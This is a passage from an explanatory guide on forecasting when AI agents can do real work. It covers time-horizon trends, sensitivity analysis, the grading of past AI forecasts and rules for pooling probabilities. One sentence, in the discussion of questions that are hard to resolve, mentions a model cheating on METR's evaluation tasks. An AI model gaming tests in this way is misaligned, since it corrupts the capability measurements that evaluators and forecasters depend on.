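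As an invented example, suppose the doubling time has a mean of 122 days and a standard deviation of 30 days, and the error in the starting horizon has a standard deviation of half a doubling, or a factor of about 1.4. The forecast date for a 40-hour horizon then has a standard deviation of 127 days, and about 80% of the simulated dates fall between 290 and 610 days after April 2026.

That range holds only if the two errors are independent, and they may not be. If testers overestimated the newest models, the true starting horizon is shorter and the true doubling time is longer, and both delay the date. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two errors, the standard deviation rises to 152 days. A simulation that draws each input independently omits this correlation, so its range is too narrow.

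Kwa and colleagues estimated when AI would reach a 50% time horizon of one working month (167 hours). They randomly perturbed their data 10,000 times for each source of error. They resampled the tasks, runs and models in turn, varied the statistical settings, and multiplied the human completion times by random factors. Their central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% range about two years wide. The paper gives the end of that range as mid-2030 in one place and mid-2031 in another.

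Using only models from 2024 and 2025 changed the result much more, bringing the date forward to 2027 or even late 2026. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in that version because it relied on seven models. They also warned that their chart left out what they considered the main sources of uncertainty, which were future changes in the trend and whether the results apply to real work. The warning was justified, because the April 2026 model had a 50% horizon of 17.4 hours, which would reach 167 hours in May 2027 if it doubled every four months. That is about a year before their range begins.

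### Dividing the variance among the inputs

A Monte Carlo range doesn't show which input is responsible for it. To find out, a forecaster can hold one input at a particular value, average the date over all the others, and repeat this for each value the input might take. The more these averages vary, the more the input matters:

share due to an input = variance of these averages / total variance of the date

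In the invented example, with independent errors and n doublings to go, the total variance in days squared is:

(30 × n)² + (122 × 0.5)² + (30 × 0.5)²

The terms come from the doubling time, the starting horizon and the interaction between them.

| Target | Standard deviation of the date | Doubling time | Starting horizon | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 75 days | 30% | 66% | 4% |
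| 40 hours | 127 days | 76% | 23% | 1% |
| 167 hours | 184 days | 88% | 11% | 1% |

A forecaster with an eight-hour target would learn most from a better measurement of today's agents. That would help little with a month-long target, for which she would need to know more about the pace of progress.

These shares also depend on the assumed ranges. If the standard deviation of the doubling time were 15 days instead of 30, the doubling time's share for the 40-hour target would fall from 76% to about 45%. The method can't include the possibility that agents never reach the target, because "never" has no date from which to calculate a variance. The consultant gives some probability to "never", so she should instead measure how each input changes the chance of success by the end of 2028.

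### How uncertain is the starting horizon?

A 20% error may be too small to consider. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) examines how much reasonable modelling choices change the measured horizons of recent models. The study gives no dates, but the last column here shows its results converted with the crossing-date formula.

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on the horizon | Effect on the date, at 122 days per doubling |
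|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the test | Often a factor of 2 either way | 122 days either way |
| Shape of the success curve | 50% horizon up to 35% lower | Up to 76 days later |
| | 80% horizon up to 100% higher | Up to 122 days earlier |
| Excluding public tasks (Claude Opus 4.6) | 50% horizon 40% lower | 90 days later |
| Errors in human completion times | 50% horizon 0 to 60% lower | Up to 161 days later |
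| | 80% horizon 0 to 50% higher | Up to 71 days earlier |

The choice of curve affects the 50% and 80% horizons in opposite directions because models sometimes fail very easy tasks. METR's standard curve can fit these failures only by sloping more gently, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. METR showed this by changing the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change improved its record, and its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. The consultant cares more about the 80% horizon, so correcting the curve would make her forecast dates earlier.

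The human completion times are rough too. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses are within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are therefore likely to be overestimates. METR tried to correct for this by adding more noise, observing the effect and extrapolating back to no noise, but it considers the result very uncertain.

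Some of these errors would also change the slope of the trend. For example, the correction for noisy times made little difference to the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5. Suppose someone calculates a doubling time of 122 days from two models released two years apart, but the newer model's true horizon is 30% lower than the estimate, while the older model's estimate is correct. The true doubling time is then about 133 days. A forecaster who varied the starting horizon but kept the doubling time fixed would miss this.

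METR still considers task selection the biggest source of uncertainty. Most of its alternative results stayed within the published intervals, but those intervals are wide, so the starting horizon is still imprecise.

### When the formula is wrong

The analysis so far has varied the inputs but kept the same formula, which assumes that every doubling takes equally long. Sampling the inputs can't show whether that is true. To test the assumption, a forecaster has to replace the formula with another one.

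*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, compared four growth curves: METR's constant doubling time, two that accelerate and one that levels off. The curves predicted the test results about equally well, but their forecasts differed widely. The reanalysis also found that two reasonable definitions of an 80% horizon, one for tasks of average difficulty for their length and one for tasks picked at random, gave lengths about ten times apart. Yet in a worked example with a very distant target and equal weight on the two accelerating curves, the choice of definition moved the average date by only about ten months. People who work with METR replied that its own figures are closer to the random-task definition.

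The AI Futures Project's April 2025 model shows how much the curve can matter. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. Their simpler method started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months, and sampled most of the other inputs. Jurkovic's central figure for the horizon a superhuman coder would need on METR's tasks was 1.5 months of work, and Lifland's was ten years, about 80 times longer, yet both got a median of 2027.

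Lifland gave a 45% chance to constant doubling times, 45% to doubling times that shrink by 10% each time, and 10% to doubling times that grow by 10%. Using only the central inputs, and leaving out the model's allowances for cost and for AI speeding up research, each curve gives these waiting times:

| Curve | Months to reach 1.5 months of work | Months to reach 10 years of work |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 29 | 37 |
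| Every doubling takes the same time | 45 | 73 |
| Each doubling takes 10% more time | 71 | 168 |

The accelerating curve reaches Lifland's much harder target only eight months after Jurkovic's. The first n doublings take a total of 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months, which is always less than 45, so the curve reaches every target within 45 months.

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the computational physicist titotal argues that this curve drives the result and has little evidence behind it. Titotal reports that when a Reddit user changed the model's starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still in 2026 and the median was 2035. In the table's simpler calculation, that change adds only eight months to the accelerating curve's 37 months, but more than 13 years to the constant curve. Low sensitivity to an input is therefore not always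 reassuring, because it can mean that the formula hardly uses the data.

titotal then fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers. Both fitted well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a few months. Running the model backwards revealed another problem. It implied that AI research in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022, while Jurkovic's own estimate of the gain from AI tools was 3% to 30%.

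The modellers accepted several of these criticisms and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They agreed that their choice of accelerating curve was fairly arbitrary, but found titotal's alternative less plausible. They also defended including influences that nobody has measured well, such as AI speeding up its own development. They said that ruling out the accelerating curve would make a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 much less likely, but the chance would still be above 10%.

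Leaving out a factor for lack of data means assuming that it has no effect, which is also a guess. But when a few guesses determine the date, readers should treat the forecast as the modellers' judgement, even if it comes from thousands of simulations. In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic added a disclaimer that their forecast relied substantially on intuition.

Testing only a narrow range of values can hide the same problem. In their other method, Lifland and Jurkovic used an S-curve to estimate when AI would score 1.5 on a benchmark of research tasks. They reported that changing the curve's assumed ceiling of 2 by 0.25 in either direction moved the date by only about half a year. titotal pointed out that with a ceiling of 1.4, the curve would never reach 1.5. A ceiling of 1.4 is probably too low, since the benchmark's designers had given ceilings that averaged about 1.67, but the example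 shows that an assumption can have a small effect within the tested range and a large one outside it.

Lifland's May 2025 revision moved the median from 2027 to 2029 for the simpler method and from 2028 to 2030 for the other. The modellers later disclosed a programming error that had overstated how much AI would speed up research and shifted the median by about nine months. Varying the inputs would not have exposed this error, because every simulation contained it. The modellers published a new model in December 2025. The following month, METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) gave the example, mentioned earlier, of one parameter in an AI Futures Project model that can move the date from 2028 to 2050.

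### A weak claim of robustness

Forecasters sometimes call a result robust after testing only small changes. Refai-Ahmed, Tatipamula and colleagues (2025), in *When Intelligence Overloads Infrastructure*, forecast how many AI agents will exist in 2036 and how much internet traffic they will create. They start with 25 billion connected devices in 2026 and two agents per device. In their exponential version, devices grow by 5% a year and agents per device rise to 100 by 2036:

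25 billion × 1.05¹⁰ × 100 ≈ 4,070 billion agents

Their logistic version is an S-curve with a ceiling of 5,000 billion. It starts from the same 50 billion agents, with a growth rate of 0.4:

5,000 billion / (1 + 99 × e⁻⁴) ≈ 1,780 billion agents

The exponential forecast is 2.3 times the logistic one. A third version uses a Gompertz curve, an S-curve that slows down more gradually than it speeds up. The printed Gompertz formula gives almost no agents in 2026 and, with the same growth rate, about 800 billion in 2036. Correcting it to start at 50 billion raises the 2036 forecast to about 4,600 billion, a bigger change than switching between the exponential and logistic curves.

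Refai-Ahmed and colleagues report that changing growth rates by 1% can change the results by up to 30%, and conclude that this confirms their growth assumptions are robust. It is unclear how they got 30%. Raising both growth rates in the exponential version by one percentage point raises the result by about 18%. Varying a growth rate within each curve also can't show whether the curve is right, and their own curves differ by far more than 30%.

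The starting figures need testing too. The paper says there may be two to five agents per device in 2026, but the calculation uses two. With five, the logistic forecast rises from 1,780 billion to about 2,900 billion. For traffic, the paper gives 100 exabytes a day in 2026 in one place and 0.5 to 1 in another.

Even a sound version would not help the consultant, because it would forecast how many agents exist, not what they can do. The paper's definition of an agent includes chatbots and small software services, so a trillion agents could be running in 2036 without any that can rebook her train.

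### Which assumptions could change the consultant's decision?

Even a large change in the date matters to her only if it moves the date from one side of December 2028, when her assistant's contract ends, to the other. Suppose arranging a client visit would take a newcomer two hours (an invented figure). She calculates when agents will be able to do it, starting from April 2026 and varying three assumptions: the doubling time, the gap between software and computer use, and the success rate she requires. For 95% success, she uses METR's curve, which puts the 95% horizon about 2.8 doublings behind the 80% horizon.

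| Doubling time | Computer-use horizons are shorter by a factor of | Date for 80% success | Date for 95% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four months | 40 | November 2027 | October 2028 |
| Four months | 100 | April 2028 | March 2029 |
| Six months | 40 | August 2028 | January 2030 |
| Six months | 100 | April 2029 | September 2030 |

Three of the four dates fall within the contract if 80% success is enough, but only one does if she needs 95%. Raising the required success rate delays the date by 11 to 17 months. The slower doubling time delays it by 9 to 18 months, and the wider gap between software and computer use by only 5 to 8. Of these three assumptions, she can choose only the success rate. If she checks every booking before paying, she may be able to accept 80% for client visits while still requiring 95% for her accounts.

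She can also better estimate the gap between software and computer use by timing a newcomer on a few bookings and giving the same bookings to current agents. The future doubling time is harder to learn in advance, so a break clause would be more useful than another calculation. When she combines her sources later, she will also need to vary the weight she gives each one.

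## How accurate have recent forecasts been?

The consultant knows which assumptions affect her dates most, but she chose their ranges herself and may have made them all too narrow. She can compare the ranges with the errors in other people's forecasts. Several forecasters made numerical forecasts for 2025 and 2026, and some have since graded their own.

### Three ways to score a forecast

For an event that either happens or doesn't, forecasters usually use the Brier score. If p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

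Brier score = (p − o)²

Lower Brier scores are better. The consultant gave a 60% chance that an agent will pass her accounts test by the end of 2028. She will score 0.16 if one does and 0.36 if none does. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. On the questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, superforecasters averaged 0.081 and GPT-4.5, then the best language model, averaged 0.101. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect to score 0.21 by saying 70% and 0.25 by saying 90%.

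The simplest check on forecasts of quantities is interval coverage, the share of a forecaster's intervals that contain the true value. About 80% of a forecaster's 80% intervals should contain it. But a forecaster could pass this check by making eight of every ten intervals absurdly wide and the other two absurdly narrow.

The quantile score prevents this by penalising distance from the truth. If a forecaster gives q as the quantile τ (0.5 for the median, 0.9 for the 90th percentile) and the true value is y:

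score = τ × (y − q) if y is at least q, and (1 − τ) × (q − y) if y is below q

Suppose two people forecast how many of the consultant's 20 past jobs next year's best agent will complete. They give the same median but different ranges, and she adds up the scores for their three quantiles (invented figures, lower is better):

| 10th percentile, median, 90th percentile | Score if the agent completes 15 | Score if it completes 19 |
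|---|---|---|
| 8, 12, 16 | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| 2, 12, 19 | 3.2 | 5.2 |

The narrower range scores better when it contains the result and worse when it doesn't.

### The AI Digest survey

Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people forecast AI progress to the end of 2025 in a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. Epoch AI describes them as mostly junior people who expected rapid progress. Half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than workers. They answered up to eleven questions, seven of them about quantities:

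| Quantity | Value given to forecasters | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
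| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the organisers then raised the starting values to about 72% for SWE-bench Verified and about 24% for FrontierMath. Among forecasters who had answered the FrontierMath question earlier, the median forecast was lower than the score o3 had already reached by the end of 2024.

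The median forecast was close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on Cybench and OSWorld. Revenue was almost twice the median forecast, and public concern was less than a third of its median forecast.

Out-of-date starting values contributed to two of the underestimates. The revenue forecast started from OpenAI's August 2024 revenue, but Epoch AI puts the end-of-year total for the companies at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which from $6.4 billion would give about $22 billion and remove roughly 40% of the shortfall. The rest of the shortfall arose because forecasters underestimated growth, which was almost fivefold. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) acknowledge in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that they gave 35% as the best Cybench score without knowing that a US government institute had already measured 45%. Some forecasters also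 wrongly expected companies not to disclose high hacking scores.

The survey's median forecast of 88% for SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, was too high, as was Pimpale and colleagues' forecast of 87%. Epoch AI doubts that faulty tasks held scores down, because separate analyses estimated that 5% to 10% of tasks were faulty, and 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model. But OpenAI's audit found serious faults in at least 16% of the tasks, so it now seems more likely that faulty tasks limited scores.

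### Why one year proves little

About 77% of participants' 906 usable intervals contained the outcome, close to the ideal 80%. However, the intervals covered only seven outcomes, so a change in one outcome could shift this percentage noticeably. If revenue had only tripled, for example, many more intervals would have contained it, even though the forecasts were no better.

Seven outcomes are also too few to judge one forecaster's calibration. Suppose one forecaster's 80% intervals contain the truth 80% of the time in the long run, and another's only 60% of the time. If the questions are independent, the first has a 28% chance of getting exactly five out of seven right and the second has a 26% chance, so that score barely helps distinguish the well-calibrated forecaster from the overconfident one.

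The questions weren't independent. Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks tend to rise together, perhaps because they depend on the same underlying ability. If errors on n questions have an average correlation of r, their average is about as informative as this number of independent errors:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Five benchmarks with an assumed correlation of 0.6 provide about as much evidence as 1.5 independent ones. The survey also found no clear difference in accuracy between people who expected machines to surpass workers by 2030 and people who expected it later. The later group's benchmark forecasts were slightly more accurate, but a gap of that size could easily be chance.

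### Cotra's predictions for 2026

Ajeya Cotra came third in the survey and still forecast revenue of only about $17 billion. In January 2026, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she gave new forecasts for the end of the year:

| Quantity | 20th percentile | Median | 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 50% time horizon measured by METR | 15 hours | 24 hours | About 40 hours |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $60 billion | $110 billion | $300 billion |
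| Americans who call computers or technology the top problem | 1% | 2% | 7% |

By early March she thought her time horizon forecast was much too low. She guessed in Planned Obsolescence that the true figure would exceed 100 hours by December, if anyone could measure it. In November, Kinniment and colleagues estimated GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at about a working week, according to a news report relayed by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

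If that means 40 hours at 50% success, it equals her 80th percentile, her January median was 0.7 doublings too low, and her revised guess is at least 1.3 doublings too high. She may therefore have overcorrected, but one more doubling before the end of December would make her revised guess closer than her January median. METR has also changed its tasks since January, as she expected.

Her revenue forecast will probably prove too low. Thezvi's *AI #190* puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. The other two companies would need only $43 billion between them to reach her median, and OpenAI alone was at about $20 billion at the end of 2025. Her forecast of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a latent ability score, looks about right. The index would have to rise 15 points in a year, from 154. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких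 исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, gives recent growth as 14 points a year by Epoch AI's estimate and 16.4 by OpenAI's.

Cotra also chose five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do by December, and five harder ones that she put at about 20%. In August she reviewed them in Planned Obsolescence with help from two AI models. AI had clearly done two of the easier five, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, and had probably done a third, making a simple visual novel. Of the harder five, it had arguably done only one, producing publishable mathematics.

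She judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but the number of successes gives weaker support for that. Her probabilities implied about five successes by December, and by mid-August she had two clear ones and two arguable ones.

Cotra's logistics tasks are the closest to the consultant's correspondence. The easier one was to organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, including finding a date, tracking replies and ordering food. She could not tell whether agents could do it. The harder one, organising a wedding with 100 guests, was still far off, and she expected poor reliability and judgement to be serious obstacles. A forecast that assumed agents would improve as rapidly at party planning as they had at mathematics would have been too optimistic.

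### A five-year forecast overtaken in weeks

LEAP's expert panel underestimated progress more clearly. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, they forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

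The gap is smaller than it sounds because, as a reader pointed out, the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. When the experts answered, the four leading models had each solved one problem, but together they had solved three different ones. A score of 33% on 15 problems has a 95% interval of roughly 15% to 58%. The forecasting question also counts the best score by any model, and the website changes its problems over time, so a lucky result on one set can determine how the question resolves.

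Even so, the forecast was too low. The institute had earlier found that experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

### Grading AI 2027

AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred on most of the quantities that the group later graded. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) expresses the result as a pace, where 1 means progress kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means it was half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025, and the scenario had leading companies reaching $500 billion in June. OpenAI reached that valuation by October, taking about six months instead of two, which is a pace of about one third.

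The overall pace was about 65%. The creators first averaged within categories, because seven of the 15 individual predictions were about computing power. Across the individual predictions, the mean pace was 75% and the median was 84%.

The categories differed widely:

- SWE-bench Verified reached 74.5% by mid-2025, when the story had it at 85%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the story.
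- METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the project's model. Against the graph originally published with the story, which contained an error, the pace was 0.66.
- AI's contribution to the speed of research was far behind, mainly because the creators had lowered their estimate of what it was when the story began.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised its estimate of the overall pace to between 70% and 90%. But it also dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including one for SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 that was far off, and this may explain part of the rise.

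In November, Lifland and colleagues reached a very different conclusion about one measure. After METR's study of Anthropic, they estimated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, five months ahead of the story. Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, the chance of this was below 4%. If the estimate is right, a 4% forecast has a Brier score of 0.92, close to the worst possible. thezvi recalls that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had also expected a smaller speed-up this year, of 1.15 to 1.3 times.

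But METR's estimate is very uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times, and attributed perhaps 80% of it to AI. The 4% forecast may therefore be less wrong than it appears.

### Do the errors point in one direction?

Whether forecasts were too high or too low depended partly on who made them. LEAP's experts expected fairly slow progress, and their forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro were too low. *AI 2027* predicted very fast progress, and its forecasts were mostly too high. The AI Digest participants also expected fast progress, but some of their benchmark forecasts were too high and others too low.

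Whether forecasts were too high or too low also depended on what they were forecasting. Forecasters underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern, although both are effects on the world outside the laboratory. Revenue shows what customers pay but is a poor measure of the hours they save. Benchmarks have risen faster than experts expected, but progress has been slower than *AI 2027* predicted, so the consultant can't correct her forecasts by moving every date in the same direction.

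The same forecast can seem too low on a benchmark and too high for real work. Naam calculates that at 80% success, agents handle research tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google. He concludes that *AI 2027* overestimated the length of real tasks by a factor of more than 100. This large error comes from treating a benchmark forecast as a forecast of real work. *AI 2027* made its forecast on METR's scale, where it was far more accurate, and warned that real work might differ.

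Agents are also getting better at real work. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March, although staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents.

Forecasters also tend to revise their forecasts in the same direction at the same time. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compared published forecasts from well-known researchers and forecasting groups. Most of those who revised their dates during 2025 moved them later, while everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. Averaging their forecasts would not cancel an error they all share. FutureSearch adds that forecasters who can predict the direction of their next revision should make it now.

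Errors within one model can also add up. A comment under the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* quotes the blogger Scott Alexander on an older model by Cotra. The model was close on spending and on the price of computing, but it assumed that algorithms improved by 30% a year when the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, that difference grows to a factor of about 65. Several smaller errors went in the same direction and made the forecast worse.

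### What the record cannot settle

Forecasters who publish precise predictions and later grade them are probably not typical. The State of AI Report, an annual review, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025. Its 48% hit rate could reflect either poor judgement or bold predictions. Grading can also take a long time. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) assesses eight major predictions from a 2024 essay that expected AGI by 2027. After two years, four were still open or too early to grade.

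Companies also choose which evidence to release. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's study, calling it proprietary. Outsiders therefore can't check the result that led several forecasters to change their predicted dates.

Other questions relied on measures that changed before anyone could settle them. The AI Digest survey included four questions about whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the rating system and stopped rating persuasion. Binksmith and colleagues then expected that the question on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would be impossible to settle, but Epoch AI later counted it as a yes.

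That decision changes the score considerably. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for the disputed question. If all three are counted as yes, the average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Without the disputed question, it is 0.14.

The benchmark questions had similar problems. The final RE-Bench score covered five of the seven tasks, and the Cybench score covered 39 of 40. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025. The answer to Cotra's time horizon question depends on how METR treats cheating. For GPT-5.6 Sol, that choice alone could make her median forecast of 24 hours much too high or much too low.

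A forecast may also change the outcome it predicts. Lifland and colleagues use their 2027 forecast to argue for pausing or slowing frontier AI development. If governments or companies did so, the predicted AI researcher might not arrive in 2027, and anyone scoring the forecast would mark it wrong even if its technical reasoning had been sound. A forecast could also speed up development by persuading investors to provide more funding or companies to race each other. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the forecast, so the size of either effect is hard to estimate.

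Since August, the AI Futures Project has made its forecasts conditional on AI developing as fast as technically feasible. This separates the technical question from the political one, but nobody can score the forecasts directly if development slows. OpenAI's pauses in training during 2026 already make it debatable whether the condition holds.

To plan her hiring, the consultant needs to forecast what will actually happen, so she has to allow for a slowdown herself. Suppose she gives an agent a 70% chance of being ready by the end of 2028 if nobody deliberately slows development, and 40% if someone does (invented figures). If she thinks a slowdown is 20% likely, her overall forecast is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40%, or 64%.

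## How are the sources combined into one forecast?

In her table of five categories, the consultant gave agents a 0.6 chance of being ready to use websites and apps for her by the end of 2028. She got that figure by combining three others: 75% from a trend, 50% from her panel of experts and 40% from her scenarios. (These figures, like all her numbers, are illustrative.)

### The procedure

1. Fix the question. By 31 December 2028, will an agent on general sale for at most $40 a month complete at least 16 of 20 bookings and online forms from her diary, if she checks each one before paying?
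2. Divide the work into categories and forecast each one separately.
3. Collect the data and correct them, including any scores that come from vendors.
4. Fit a trend to the corrected data and extend it to the deadline.
5. Ask experts about whatever the data leave out. OSWorld 2.0 uses copies of websites, so it can't show how often real sites will block agents.
6. Estimate the chance of success within each scenario, then weight the scenarios.
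7. Pool the results, which means combining several probabilities for the same event into one by a stated rule. She chooses the rule and the weights before calculating, so that she can't pick the ones that give the answer she wants.
8. Change the inputs and the weights to see how far the result moves.
9. Write down the forecast, its inputs and the dates on which she will revise it.

Each of the six methods has a different job in this procedure:

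| Method | Job | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Show what agents can do now | Data for the trend |
| Vendor reports | Fill gaps in the data | Corrected data for the trend |
| Time-series analysis | Extend past results to 2028 | A probability |
| Expert elicitation | Judge what the data leave out | A probability, with reasons |
| Scenarios | Show how the answer depends on the pace of progress | A probability for each scenario |
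| Sensitivity analysis | Find the inputs that matter most | A range around the result |

She pools probabilities from only three of the methods. The trend already includes benchmark and vendor results, so she doesn't count them separately.

### Three probabilities for one category

Three of the four dates she calculated earlier from the trend for 80% success at arranging a client visit fall before the end of 2028. She treats all four as equally likely, which is crude, and gets a 75% chance of reaching that level by then.

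Her panel's forecast is 50%. The panellists expect agents to be good enough by then but doubt that every travel site will allow them access.

For the scenarios, she estimates how likely each one is and how likely agents are to be ready if it happens:

| Scenario | Weight | Chance of being ready | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Central | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Fast | 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.17 |
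| Total | 1.0 | | 0.40 |

She gives the trend a weight of 0.5 because it is based on the most data. She gives the panel 0.3, and the scenarios 0.2 because she guessed most of their inputs.

### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

Linear pooling is a weighted average of the probabilities. With weights w that add up to 1:

pooled p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃

0.5 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.605

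The main alternative averages log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, so 75% means odds of 3 to 1. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

ln(pooled p / (1 − pooled p)) = w₁ ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) + w₂ ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂)) + w₃ ln(p₃ / (1 − p₃))

0.5 × 1.10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × (−0.41) ≈ 0.47

Log-odds of 0.47 convert back to a probability of about 0.615. The two rules give results only one percentage point apart because none of her three figures is close to 0 or 1.

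Linear pooling and log-odds pooling differ much more when a source is nearly certain. If one source gives 50% and another gives 0.1%, weighting them equally produces 25% by linear pooling and 3% by log-odds. The 3% is better if the low figure comes from someone who knows that the big travel sites are about to ban agents, while 25% is safer if the low figure comes from a faulty spreadsheet.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a thesis on combining expert knowledge, illustrates the case for log-odds pooling with the example of a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert has looked under the first bed and another under the second, and neither saw the monster. Together, their evidence almost proves that it is under the third. Linear pooling gives the third bed only a 50% chance, while log-odds pooling, extended to three outcomes, gives it about 95%. The thesis adds that log-odds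 pooling has typically done better on real forecasts, although linear pooling often beats more elaborate methods.

Linear pooling is the right way to combine scenarios. Only one of the consultant's three scenarios can happen, so the overall probability is the weighted average of the probabilities within them. Averaging their log-odds would wrongly give 37% rather than 40%.

Linear pooling also keeps probabilities for different dates consistent. Suppose one source gives a 60% chance that agents become ready by the end of 2027 and a 20% chance during 2028, while another gives 10% and 30%. With equal weights, linear pooling gives 35% and 25%, which add up to 60%. Pooling the two sources' totals of 80% and 40% also gives 60%. Averaging log-odds instead gives 29% and 25%, which add up to 54%, but averaging the log-odds of the totals gives 62%.

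Log-odds pooling has a different kind of consistency. If new evidence triples the odds in all three of the consultant's sources, she gets 83% whether she updates the sources before pooling them or updates the pooled forecast afterwards. With linear pooling, she gets 81% in one order and 82% in the other. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) cites a proof that no formula can have both kinds of consistency. It also cites critics who think this doesn't matter, because a pooled forecast is nobody's belief and need not behave like one.

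Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, argue that linear pooling has a "procedural" justification but not an "epistemic" one. Roughly, it can be a fair way for a group to settle on a figure, but it isn't the right way to combine what the members know. The consultant is combining evidence and has no group to be fair to, so the objection applies to her. She uses linear pooling anyway, because the difference is one point and she wants her yearly figures to add up.

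Pooling whole distributions of dates usually gives a wider range. Suppose two forecasts each have a standard deviation of six months and their central dates are a year apart. An equal mixture has a standard deviation of about 8.5 months, because it also includes the gap between the central dates. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, explains that this makes the pooled forecast too wide if each forecast was already well calibrated. If the original forecasts were too narrow, the extra width can be an improvement.

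### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Researchers have repeatedly found that a plain average of forecasts does as well as, or better than, an average weighted by the sources' past performance. They call this the forecast combination puzzle, because it seems obvious that better sources should get more weight.

Wang and colleagues trace the combining of forecasts back to 1906, when Francis Galton collected 787 guesses of an ox's weight at a competition. The average was very close to the true weight, and the middle guess was within nine pounds of it. In a forecasting competition with 1,001 data series, published in 1982, a simple average of the methods' forecasts beat the individual methods. In a 2018 successor with 100,000 series, an equally weighted combination came third on the yearly data.

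The usual explanation is that weights are hard to estimate and that even perfect ones gain little. Suppose two sources have typical errors of 10 and 12 percentage points, with a correlation of 0.8 between the errors (invented figures). If neither source is biased, the weight on the better one that minimises the error of the combination is:

w = (12² − 0.8 × 10 × 12) / (10² + 12² − 2 × 0.8 × 10 × 12) ≈ 0.92

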